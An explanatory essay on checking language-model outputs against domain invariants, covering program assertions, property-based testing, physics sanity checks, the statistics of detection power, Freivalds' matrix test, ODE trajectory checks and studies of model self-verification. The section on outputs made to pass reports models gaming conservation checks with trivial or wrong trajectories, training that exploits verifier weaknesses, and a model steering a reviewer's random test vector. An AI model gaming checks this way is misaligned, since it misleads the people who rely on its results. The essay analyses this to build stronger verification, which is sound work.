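# Teaching language models to check their outputs against hard domain invariants

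## Assertions in programs and sanity checks in physics

Programmers and physicists both test their results against conditions that any correct result must meet. A programmer writes an *assertion*, a statement in a program that must be true at that point and that the computer can test as the program runs. Before trusting a newly derived formula, a physicist checks its units, what it gives in cases where the answer is obvious, and whether energy is conserved. Language models now write code and solve physics problems, and they make mistakes in both. Can researchers teach a model to test its answers in the same way?

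In the broad sense, an *invariant* is a condition that every correct output in a domain must satisfy. In bookkeeping, for example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity. An accountant can enter the same wrong figure on both sides and still produce a sheet that balances, so balancing is necessary for a correct sheet but not sufficient. For language models, a *checker* is a program outside the model that tests whether the model's output satisfies an invariant.

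### Assertions, from Turing to Meyer

The practice of writing assertions about programs is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. On 24 June 1949, Alan Turing gave a paper called "Checking a large routine" at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge (Turing Archive, *AMT/B/8*). Turing asked how to make sure that a routine was right. He proposed that the programmer supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole would easily follow (quoted in Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*).

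Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition, and Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces his example. The numbers 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 add up to 26104. Someone who sees only the total has to redo the whole addition in one go, because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column, a second person can check each column separately, such as 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29, in any order, and then add the column totals to confirm the result. Turing then did the same for a routine that computes n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition, with a table telling a human checker what each storage location had to hold at each marked point. He also asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops, as evidence that the routine ends.

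*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) turned this into a formal method. It attaches a proposition to every connection in a program's flowchart and requires a proof for each command that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is too. Induction on the number of commands executed then shows that a run that starts from a true proposition never arrives at a false one. As with the column totals, a fact about the whole program follows from facts about its parts.

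In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare adapted the method from flowcharts to program text. In today's notation, the central formula is {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program S starts, then Q is true when S finishes. P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. A loop also needs a *loop invariant*, an assertion that is true before the loop begins and after every pass through it.

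Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The loop invariant is x = r + y × q. When the program divides 17 by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q equals 17 each time. The loop stops at (2, 3) because 2 is less than 5. The postcondition, x = r + y × q and r < y, is then true.

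If the programmer types y < r instead of y ≤ r, the loop stops immediately when dividing 5 by 5, leaving quotient 0 and remainder 5. The loop invariant still holds, since 5 = 5 + 5 × 0. But r < y is false, so asserting it at the end of the program catches the error.

Hoare called the proved property "necessary (but not sufficient)" for correctness. One reason is that the proof covers only runs that finish, and a call with y = 0 subtracts zero forever. Turing used a decreasing quantity to prove that a routine finishes, and Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, includes one in a modern version of the factorial routine for Why3, a program-verification tool. Its precondition is n ≥ 0, its postcondition is that the result equals n!, the invariant of the outer loop is that the variable u equals r! with r between 0 and n, and the decreasing quantity is n − r.

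Floyd and Hoare wanted to prove programs correct. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used assertions in everyday code, written in the programming language Eiffel, and explained them with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must bring a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and in return the courier must deliver it within four hours. Likewise, the caller of a routine must satisfy its precondition, and the routine must then satisfy its postcondition. A failed precondition therefore reveals a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition reveals a bug in the routine.

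Meyer added the *class invariant*, a condition on every object of a given type. In a binary tree, for instance, the parent of a node's left child must be that node. The condition must hold after a program creates the object and after every operation that outside code can call, though an operation may break it temporarily while running. Eiffel can evaluate all these assertions as a program runs and raise an exception when one fails. It also accepts the assertion "True", which every state of the program satisfies. This is the extreme case of a *vacuous check*, which almost any output would pass, so passing it carries no information.

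Industry came to use assertions mainly to diagnose errors, more than to prove programs correct. Hoare (2003), in *Assertions*, reported more than a quarter of a million of them in the code of Microsoft's Office products. They allowed a massive suite of tests to run unattended overnight. A failed assertion triggered a dump of the program's state, which a programmer analysed the next morning. Where the first failure occurred was a good clue to the cause.

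### A sorting routine with half its postcondition

Writing an assertion is easier than knowing which assertions to write. A routine that sorts a list of numbers has two postconditions. The output must be in order, and it must contain the same elements as the input. The Python routine below tests only for order.

```
def sort(xs):
    if xs == []:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs if x < p]
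    larger  = [x for x in xs if x > p]
    out = sort(smaller) + [p] + sort(larger)
    assert in_order(out)
    return out
```

The routine picks the first number as a pivot, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and joins the pieces with the pivot between them. Given [3, 1, 3, 2], it takes 3 as the pivot, finds 1 and 2 below it and nothing above it, and returns [1, 2, 3]. The assertion passes, but one of the two 3s has disappeared because a number equal to the pivot is neither smaller nor larger. The bug could go unnoticed for years in a program whose lists seldom contain repeats.

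A second assertion, that the input and output contain the same elements, catches the error if it counts duplicates. Comparing the two lists as sets would miss it, because both reduce to {1, 2, 3}. This assertion is also insufficient alone, since a routine that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. For plain numbers, the two postconditions together allow only one output, so any output that passes both is correct. Few domains outside programming have a pair of conditions this complete.

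### Testing a property on many inputs

An assertion can fail only on an input that somebody tries. *Property-based testing* generates the inputs automatically. In the Haskell tool *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), the programmer writes a general property as a small function that returns true or false. QuickCheck evaluates the function on 100 random inputs and prints any input that makes it false. Random lists of small numbers soon include a repeat, which would expose the sorting bug above. The inputs also need checking. Claessen and Hughes tested the law that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and all 100 cases passed, but in 43 of them the list was empty. The generator had discarded random lists that were out of order, and short lists are far more likely to be in order by chance.

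The choice of property matters at least as much. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, planted eight bugs in an implementation of binary search trees, which store keys in sorted order, and recorded which properties exposed which bugs. Properties that tested only this ordering invariant missed five of the eight. An implementation in which every operation returned an empty tree would have passed them all. Postconditions, which relate an operation's result to its arguments, together exposed all eight bugs.

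*Metamorphic testing* is useful when the right output is hard to specify. The tester compares two related calls and checks whether their results stand in the expected relation. In Hughes's example, inserting two keys into a tree in either order should give the same result. QuickCheck found a counterexample almost immediately, because the property was wrong. If both insertions use the same key with different values, the later one overwrites the earlier, so the order matters. Hughes corrected for that, but the property failed again because the two orders can produce trees with the same contents and different shapes. The third version passed. Hughes had two decades of experience with the method, and his first two checks still flagged correct code. Language models that write checks make this kind of error too.

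### The physicist's checks

Physicists usually do these tests on paper or in their heads, but the tests have the same logical form as assertions, and a programmer can code most of them.

The first thing to check is the units. Suppose a student wants the period T of a pendulum, the time for one full swing out and back, given its length L in metres and the acceleration due to gravity g in metres per second squared. A student who half remembers the formula might write T = √(g/L). The units of g/L are 1/s², so the square root has units of 1/s, which is a frequency rather than a time. The student can see that the formula is wrong without solving any equation. Inverting the fraction gives √(L/g), which has units of seconds. The mass of the bob cannot appear in the formula, because neither L nor g contains kilograms to cancel it.

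Checking units cannot catch a wrong numerical factor, because a pure number has no units. The correct period of a pendulum in small swings is T = 2π√(L/g), or about 2.0 seconds for a length of one metre, but 2√(L/g) and 100√(L/g) also come out in seconds. Someone who times the swing out and forgets the swing back will get π√(L/g), half the right value. This answer also passes other tests, since the period grows with the length and becomes infinite as gravity vanishes, and one second is plausible for a one-metre pendulum. Conservation of energy reveals the error. In small swings the top speed of the bob is 2π/T times the amplitude, so halving the period doubles the calculated speed and makes the kinetic energy at the bottom four times the potential energy the bob lost on the way down.

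The remaining checks are easiest to see on a different problem. Two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from a light string over a frictionless pulley. The mass m₁ accelerates downwards at

a = g (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

- *Limiting cases.* If the masses are equal, nothing should move, and the formula gives zero. If m₂ is zero, m₁ should fall freely, and the formula gives g.
- *Symmetry.* Swapping the two masses should reverse the direction of motion and change nothing else. This is metamorphic testing under an older name: two related questions, and a known relation between the answers.
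- *Sign and size.* The heavier mass should go down, and neither should accelerate faster than g.
- *Conservation.* The potential energy that the system loses should equal the kinetic energy that it gains.

A wrong formula can pass nearly all of these checks. For example, replacing each mass by its square gives a = g (m₁² − m₂²) / (m₁² + m₂²), which has the right units and is correct in both limiting cases. Swapping the masses flips the sign, the heavier mass goes down, and the acceleration never exceeds g. But for masses of 2 kg and 1 kg, the formula gives 0.6g instead of g/3, so after a fall of any height the kinetic energy is 1.8 times the potential energy lost. Only the conservation check catches the error. How much a passed check proves therefore depends on which wrong answers it would have caught.

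### What changes when a language model gives the answer

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because of this drawing, called *sampling*, the same question can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Most recent models also write out their reasoning, often at length, before they give a final answer. In that reasoning, a model can try a derivation, put in numbers, find a problem and start again. It can also write out a units check, although writing a check in words is different from running a program.

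Developers can also train a model to change what it tends to write. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model samples outputs for a problem, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The usual score is an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. An *invariant reward* is a reward, penalty or gate that depends on whether the output satisfies an invariant, such as matching units. Much of its appeal is that a program can often compute it without a reference answer, since reference answers are scarce for hard problems.

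A raw score means little until the algorithm has something to compare it with. A score of 1 on a problem that the model always gets right should change nothing. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the comparison from the model's other attempts at the same problem. It samples a group of answers and computes for each one

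advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If the model samples eight answers and two are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens in the right answers and lowers that of tokens in the wrong ones, in small steps.

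In the basic method, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so an answer that reaches the right number through a faulty derivation gets credit for the faulty steps too. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is what would happen if a vacuous check were the only reward.

Programs and model answers also differ in what a checker can test. Hoare's postcondition applies to variables with names and definite values, and a tester can run the same program on a hundred inputs. A model asked about a pendulum returns one piece of prose: "The period is roughly two seconds, so doubling the length would bring it to about 2.8." Before a program can confirm that the ratio of the periods is close to √2, as the formula requires, an extraction step has to find both numbers, attach seconds to the 2.8, and identify it as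 the period of a pendulum twice as long.

This extraction step can introduce errors. It can misinterpret a correct answer, causing a false alarm, or miss a claim, leaving it unchecked. Developers reduce these errors by asking the model for a final answer in a fixed format or for structured data with a field for each quantity and its unit, or by having a second model extract the claims. When the output is a program, most of the difficulty disappears because assertions can go directly into the code.

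## What a passed check proves about an answer

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 physics problems and gets 600 right. A program then checks the units of every answer. It flags half of the 400 wrong answers, so the other 200 pass. It also flags 12 right answers, perhaps because the extraction step misread a unit. Of the 788 answers that pass, 588 are right, so a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 60% to about 75%.

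The share of wrong outputs that a check flags is its *detection power*, here 0.5. The share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags is its *false alarm rate*, here 0.02. Write p for the model's accuracy before the check, d for the detection power and f for the false alarm rate. A fraction p(1 − f) of all answers are right and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − d) are wrong and pass, so

P(right, given a pass) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

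The table below keeps f at 0.02.

| Detection power | Right, given a pass (p = 0.6) | Wrong, given a failure (p = 0.6) | Right, given a pass (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

Passing a check that catches only a tenth of errors should hardly change how much anyone trusts an answer, although about three-quarters of the answers that fail it are wrong. If d equals f, a pass doesn't change the probability that the answer is right. The last column covers hard problems, which the model gets right 5% of the time. On these, an answer that passes even the strongest check in the table is more likely wrong than right, because the tenth of wrong answers that the check misses still outnumber the right ones.

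It is tempting to get round a weak check by sampling new answers until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what this achieves. If s is the chance that a single answer passes, and the user draws N answers and submits a random one of those that pass, the chance of submitting a right answer is

P(right, given a pass) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With the units check, s is 0.788. The chance is 0.59 with one sample, 0.71 with two and 0.74 with three, and it never exceeds 0.75. More samples make it more likely that at least one answer passes, but they don't improve the quality of the answers that pass.

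In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often programs that pass their tests are correct, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with a few tests each. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem from each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them against a much larger test suite. For several weaker models, the programs that had passed were right less often than a single first attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, and no amount of resampling could close that gap.

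Detection power also depends on which model makes the errors. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same problems and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, but 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured a different fraction, the share of passing programs that are wrong, and found that it was higher for weaker models. Both results can hold because a strong model makes fewer errors overall. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's rates and no false alarms, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a passing program is correct if the weak model wrote it, and 0.97 if the strong one did. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, presumably because it no longer makes the obvious ones. A check's detection power therefore has to be measured again for each new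 model.

### When a second check helps

Suppose an answer must pass two checks, each with a detection power of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.02. If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing, and an answer that passes still has about a 75% chance of being right. If they miss errors independently, only a quarter of the wrong answers pass both, and the chance rises to 85%. If each catches exactly what the other misses, every answer that passes both is right. In the last two cases, the two checks together may also reject up to 4% of the right answers, because their false alarms can add up.

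For the pendulum, the units check and the check that the period grows with the length both reject √(g/L) and both miss π√(L/g), so the second check adds little to the first. Checking conservation of energy adds more because it catches π√(L/g).

Language models asked to judge the same answer often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently, roughly 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight, but a third were. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the overlap did less harm. The majority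 accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict, and the share of right answers submitted rose by up to 4.8 percentage points.

### A check that catches nearly everything

Matrix multiplication has a far stronger check than any of these. Take two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, and a third table, C, that somebody offers as their product. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that needs only 3n², or three million:

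1. Flip a coin for each of n positions to fill a vector r with zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives ABr without computing AB.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two vectors differ, C is wrong. If they agree, C passes.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a model writes 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), the second step gives (22, 50) and the third gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the wrong matrix passes. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

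A wrong matrix C passes the check with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference D between AB and C has a non-zero entry in some row j and column k. Component j of Dr is a sum, and coin k decides whether that entry is included in it. With all the other coins fixed, flipping coin k changes the sum by a non-zero amount, so at most one side of the coin can make the sum zero. A correct matrix always passes, provided the arithmetic is exact.

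One round has a detection power of at least 0.5 and no false alarms, so it is little better than the units check. Each round uses new coin flips, so the rounds, unlike the eight judges, miss errors independently. A wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability below one in a million. Drawing the entries of r from a larger set reduces misses even more. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for verifying language-model computations that a user delegates to another machine, works in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. A single round then misses a wrong product with probability at most one over the size of the field, which is less than one in a billion for a prime near two billion.

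An older way to catch faults in matrix products is to compare the sums of rows and columns. A matrix with the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51) has the same row and column sums as the true product above, but all four entries are wrong. As *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2017) points out, infinitely many errors satisfy these sums, and the problem worsens with size because the number of sums grows as n and the number of entries as n². Checking the row sums is the same as running Freivalds' test with every coin showing 1. Because the vector never changes, the sums are a weak necessary condition.

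Blum and Kannan (1995) built a general theory of such tests in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Their *program checker* takes an input, a program meant to solve some problem, and a number k chosen by the user, and it may run the program on other inputs. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must report a bug with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept with at least that probability. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on some others, the checker may either accept or report a bug. The checker's own work must also take substantially less time than the best known way of computing the answer, so that it cannot simply solve the problem again. Freivalds' test with k rounds meets all of these conditions.

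Hoare's method proves a property of a program for every input, but it requires the program's text and a proof for each step. A program checker verifies one answer at a time without examining how the program works. That suits language models, since nobody can write a Hoare-style proof for one. However, most invariants that physicists use are more like the row sums than like Freivalds' test.

### Three ways to get a trajectory wrong

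A differential equation specifies how fast a system changes in each state. A numerical solution, called a *trajectory*, lists the system's states at successive times. In *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, Rushdi (2026) studied solutions from six frontier models and found that a trajectory could look plausible while violating conservation laws by orders of magnitude. Rushdi identified three kinds of failure: catastrophic divergence, trivial-invariant collapse and phase drift.

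A weight on a frictionless spring illustrates all three. In suitable units, its position x changes at the rate v, its velocity v changes at the rate −x, and its energy is (x² + v²)/2. If the weight starts from rest at x = 1, the true solution is x = cos t and v = −sin t, and the energy stays at 1/2. On a graph of v against x, the state moves around a circle of radius 1 at one radian per unit of time. The energy determines the circle's radius but not where the state is on the circle.

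- *Catastrophic divergence.* Suppose the model advances in steps of 0.1, each time adding 0.1v to the position and subtracting 0.1x from the velocity. Every step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After five full swings, or 314 steps, the energy is about 23 times too large.
- *Phase drift.* Suppose the model writes x = cos(0.9t) and v = −sin(0.9t). The state stays on the right circle but moves 10% too slowly. After five true swings it has completed only four and a half, so the weight is at the wrong end, and its energy is still exactly 1/2.
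- *Trivial-invariant collapse.* Suppose every row of the trajectory reads x = 1, v = 0. The weight hangs on a stretched spring and never moves. Its energy is also exactly 1/2.

Rushdi proposes two measures that need no reference solution. The *conservation residual*, R, measures how far a conserved quantity drifts along the trajectory. R detects the first failure above but is zero for the other two. *Step consistency*, S, measures whether the trajectory obeys the differential equation locally. For the spring, a simple version of S advances each listed state accurately by 0.1 and measures the distance to the next listed state. The slow trajectory is off by about 0.01 at every step and the motionless one by about 0.1, so S detects both.

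The starting state needs its own check. A trajectory that keeps the weight at rest at x = 0 conserves energy and satisfies the equation at every step, but it is wrong only because the problem starts the weight at x = 1. If the starting state is right and every step is exact, the whole trajectory is right, by the same induction Floyd used for programs.

In practice the steps are only approximately right, and the equation determines what happens to the small errors. Numerical analysts distinguish the *residual*, the amount by which a computed solution fails to satisfy the equation, from the *global error*, its distance from the true solution (*Minimizing Residuals in ODE Integration Using Optimal Control*, 2025). For the slow spring, gaps of 0.01 add up until the weight is at the wrong end. In a chaotic system, gaps of the same size can grow exponentially. A small S therefore does not guarantee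 a small global error.

Even so, S tracked the true error well. Rushdi compared the two with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank items in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Within each model's own outputs, the correlation between S and the true error was between 0.77 and 0.99. When he left out one task at a time, it stayed between 0.81 and 0.90. This is good evidence that S can identify which of a model's trajectories to distrust. However, a ranking does not provide a cut-off for accepting a trajectory, so these correlations cannot be used as a detection power in the formula.

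Some of the models were deterministic, while the error of others varied by a factor of more than 1,000 across identical prompts. When a model varies this much, a pass on one run is poor evidence that the next run will pass, so the user has to check every output.

A model can instead write a program that solves the equation. *SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models did this well on simple problems when the prompt included enough guidance. But a program with an unsuitable solver can run without an error message and still give an invalid result, so successful execution is a weak check. When the researchers built their set of 1,000 problems, they compared each candidate program's output with the exact solution and rejected programs whose relative error exceeded 1%. This comparison is a strong check, but it requires a known answer.

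### When outputs are made to pass

Rushdi also tried asking models to preserve the invariants. Some then produced trajectories that conserved the quantity but had the wrong dynamics. He describes this as gaming in the style of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This may happen because repeating "x = 1, v = 0" conserves the spring's energy perfectly and is much easier than calculating its motion.

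Enforcing an invariant can still improve an answer. *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) compared two learned solvers for the movement of electric charge, one of which conserved total charge by construction. Across five runs, the conserving solver's average squared error was below 10⁻⁸, while the other's was about 44. In harder settings, the conserving solver's trajectory error grew, but its charge error stayed near the limit of the computer's precision. When a solver guarantees conservation, a conservation check therefore can't distinguish its accurate trajectories from its inaccurate ones.

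The general reason is that detection power is an average over the wrong answers that a model happens to produce. If we ignore false alarms, the 1,000 physics answers from earlier include 600 right answers, 200 wrong ones that the units check flags and 200 wrong ones that it misses. An instruction in the prompt, a request to revise each failed answer, or a reward in training could push the model towards answers that pass. The 200 flagged answers would then have to change, and each would become either a right answer or a wrong one that the check misses.

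If the model corrects the 200 answers that failed, 800 of the 1,000 answers are right. If it replaces them with wrong answers that have the right units, the number of right answers stays at 600. The pass rate rises from 80% to 100% in both cases, so it can't show which one happened. The detection power falls from 0.5 to zero in both cases, because the check misses every wrong answer that remains. In the second case, a passed answer has a 60% chance of being right, the same as with no check, but a calculation using the old detection power would give 75%. Which case occurs depends largely on whether the model can more easily reach a right answer or a wrong one that passes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that, in training, a model may learn to exploit a verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

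Freivalds' test holds up under this pressure because its guarantee covers every wrong matrix, however the model arrived at it. But the guarantee fails if the model knows the vector r in advance, because it can then easily construct a wrong matrix that agrees with the true product on that vector, as the matrix with the right row sums did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes the case where a language model supplies the matrix and a person then reviews it with the model's help. If the reviewer draws a fresh random vector after the matrix is fixed, a wrong matrix passes a round at most half the time. If the conversation influences the choice of vector in half of the rounds, the bound rises to three quarters, and if it does so in every round, there is no guarantee.

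A conservation law has no random vector to redraw, so a user who asks a model to conserve energy can instead test the answer with a different check, such as step consistency, that the prompt doesn't mention. The user also needs to remeasure the detection power on the new outputs, against answers verified by other means.

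## How well models find their own errors without help

Someone has to decide what a checker tests and write the program. Much of that work would be unnecessary if a model could reliably judge its own answers. In *self-verification*, a model judges whether its own output is correct, in the purest case without a program, reference answer or person to consult. This may work because checking is often easier than solving, as with Freivalds' test for matrix products. But a language model checks an answer with the same weights that produced it, so whatever caused a mistake in the answer may also cause a mistake in the check.

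### Early experiments

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models improved their answers when asked to review them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. In those experiments, the software stopped the review as soon as the model's answer matched the reference answer. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so reviewing could not lower the score.

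Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without reference answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the researchers used the reference answers to decide when to stop, and fell to 74.7% when the model decided. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the reference answers and fell to 41.8% without them. Without reference answers, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the word problems, and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of only three answers on the 200 problems it was given.

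GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers to the word problems, and it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Random changes could have the same effect, because a model that starts at 76% has about three right answers for every wrong one. The wording of the prompt also mattered. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems and 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. Asking for problems probably makes the model flag right answers as wrong more often.

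In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately how well models find errors and how well they fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. In one example, PaLM 2 was sorting four words but listed only three at the fourth step. Comparing the words in the input and output would catch that error. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. When the researchers supplied the location, accuracy rose on all five tasks. Finding errors was therefore the weak point, even though most of the models were reading another model's work.

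Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems where a program can check any answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the words disguised. GPT-4 proposed an answer and judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, a program judged the answers. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems of each kind, followed by the two rates for GPT-4's verdicts on a larger set of answers.

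| Problem | Single answer | GPT-4 as judge | Program as judge | GPT-4's detection power | GPT-4's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

GPT-4 rejected 93% of the wrong graph colourings, but only because it rejected nearly everything. It accepted 5 of 118 right colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right. Its verdicts were much better in Blocksworld, where judging its own plans raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. They were also fairly good in the Game of 24, but self-checking changed the number of problems solved from five to three, a difference too small to interpret.

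These models all answered without first writing out long reasoning, which most leading models now do. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared how the two kinds of model correct themselves. Ordinary models went back over their work almost only after something had visibly gone wrong, such as a contradiction in their own text, while reasoning models also did so when no error had surfaced. GPT-4's scores are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can find their own errors.

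### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error, such as "The answer is 3" after the question "What is 1 + 1?", in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Only the label showing who wrote the error differs. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it had the knowledge it needed.

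Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

Tsui tested how often 14 open models without reasoning training recovered from errors in their own replies, compared with the same errors in users' messages. The test used about 2,000 errors, from off-by-one answers to mistakes in long solutions. A model's "blind spot" is the relative drop in its recovery rate, so a model that recovers from 80% of errors in users' messages but only 20% in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

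Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With this change, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 90.2% of the time instead of 56.7%, about as often as the corresponding reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training data, which contains very few corrections. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished text without false starts. The median answer in the usual collections of examples contains no correction markers, such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two large collections written by reasoning models are 30 and 170. Tsui then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 short reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The blind spot also shrank on mathematical errors, even though over 98% of the examples came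 from outside mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering.

Two features of the benchmark call for caution. First, every item contains an error, so the benchmark can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which is what went wrong in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Second, the errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

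Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal explanation of the blind spot. As a model writes, its internal state at each token depends on its state at the previous one, so a small disturbance can grow or die away. A matrix describes how the disturbance changes at each step. Petrova and Vejsiu multiply these matrices together and take the product's *spectral radius*, ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the product is applied repeatedly, disturbances die away when ρ is below 1, and some grow when it is above 1. The central theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The estimates fit this. Llama-3-8B has a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2%, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B has a ρ of 0.74 and a blind spot of 7.4%.

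However, the argument has serious flaws. The proof treats an error in the model's reply as a growing disturbance and an error in the user's message as fixed text, but in Tsui's experiment both are fixed text that passes through the same model. According to another theorem, a word like "Wait" works if the relative size of its effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but the derivation leads to the opposite inequality. This threshold is also zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so a word with any effect would remove the blind spot from every model that has it. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory rules out a blind spot.

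The estimates of ρ may still measure something real, but reasoning training could lower both ρ and the blind spot without one causing the other. Tsui's explanation has better support because changing the training data changed the blind spot.

### Tests on newer models

In 2026, Kim's *SIEVE* tested six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, under four conditions: no check, a simple self-check, a self-check in a separate role, and a check by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, the simple self-check improved none of the six models. It clearly hurt Qwen3.5-4B, which lost 15.5 percentage points. The smaller losses of Qwen3.5-9B and one Gemma model were within the statistical uncertainty, as were the Gemma models' gains on the HumanEval programming problems. Self-checking can therefore badly hurt a small model, but the study can't establish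 whether it helps or hurts most of the others.

The stronger model was also an unreliable judge. It rejected between 0% and 14.4% of correct answers on GSM8K, depending on which model had written them, and it accepted up to 89.5% of Gemma's wrong answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also found that size alone doesn't predict how well a model judges itself.

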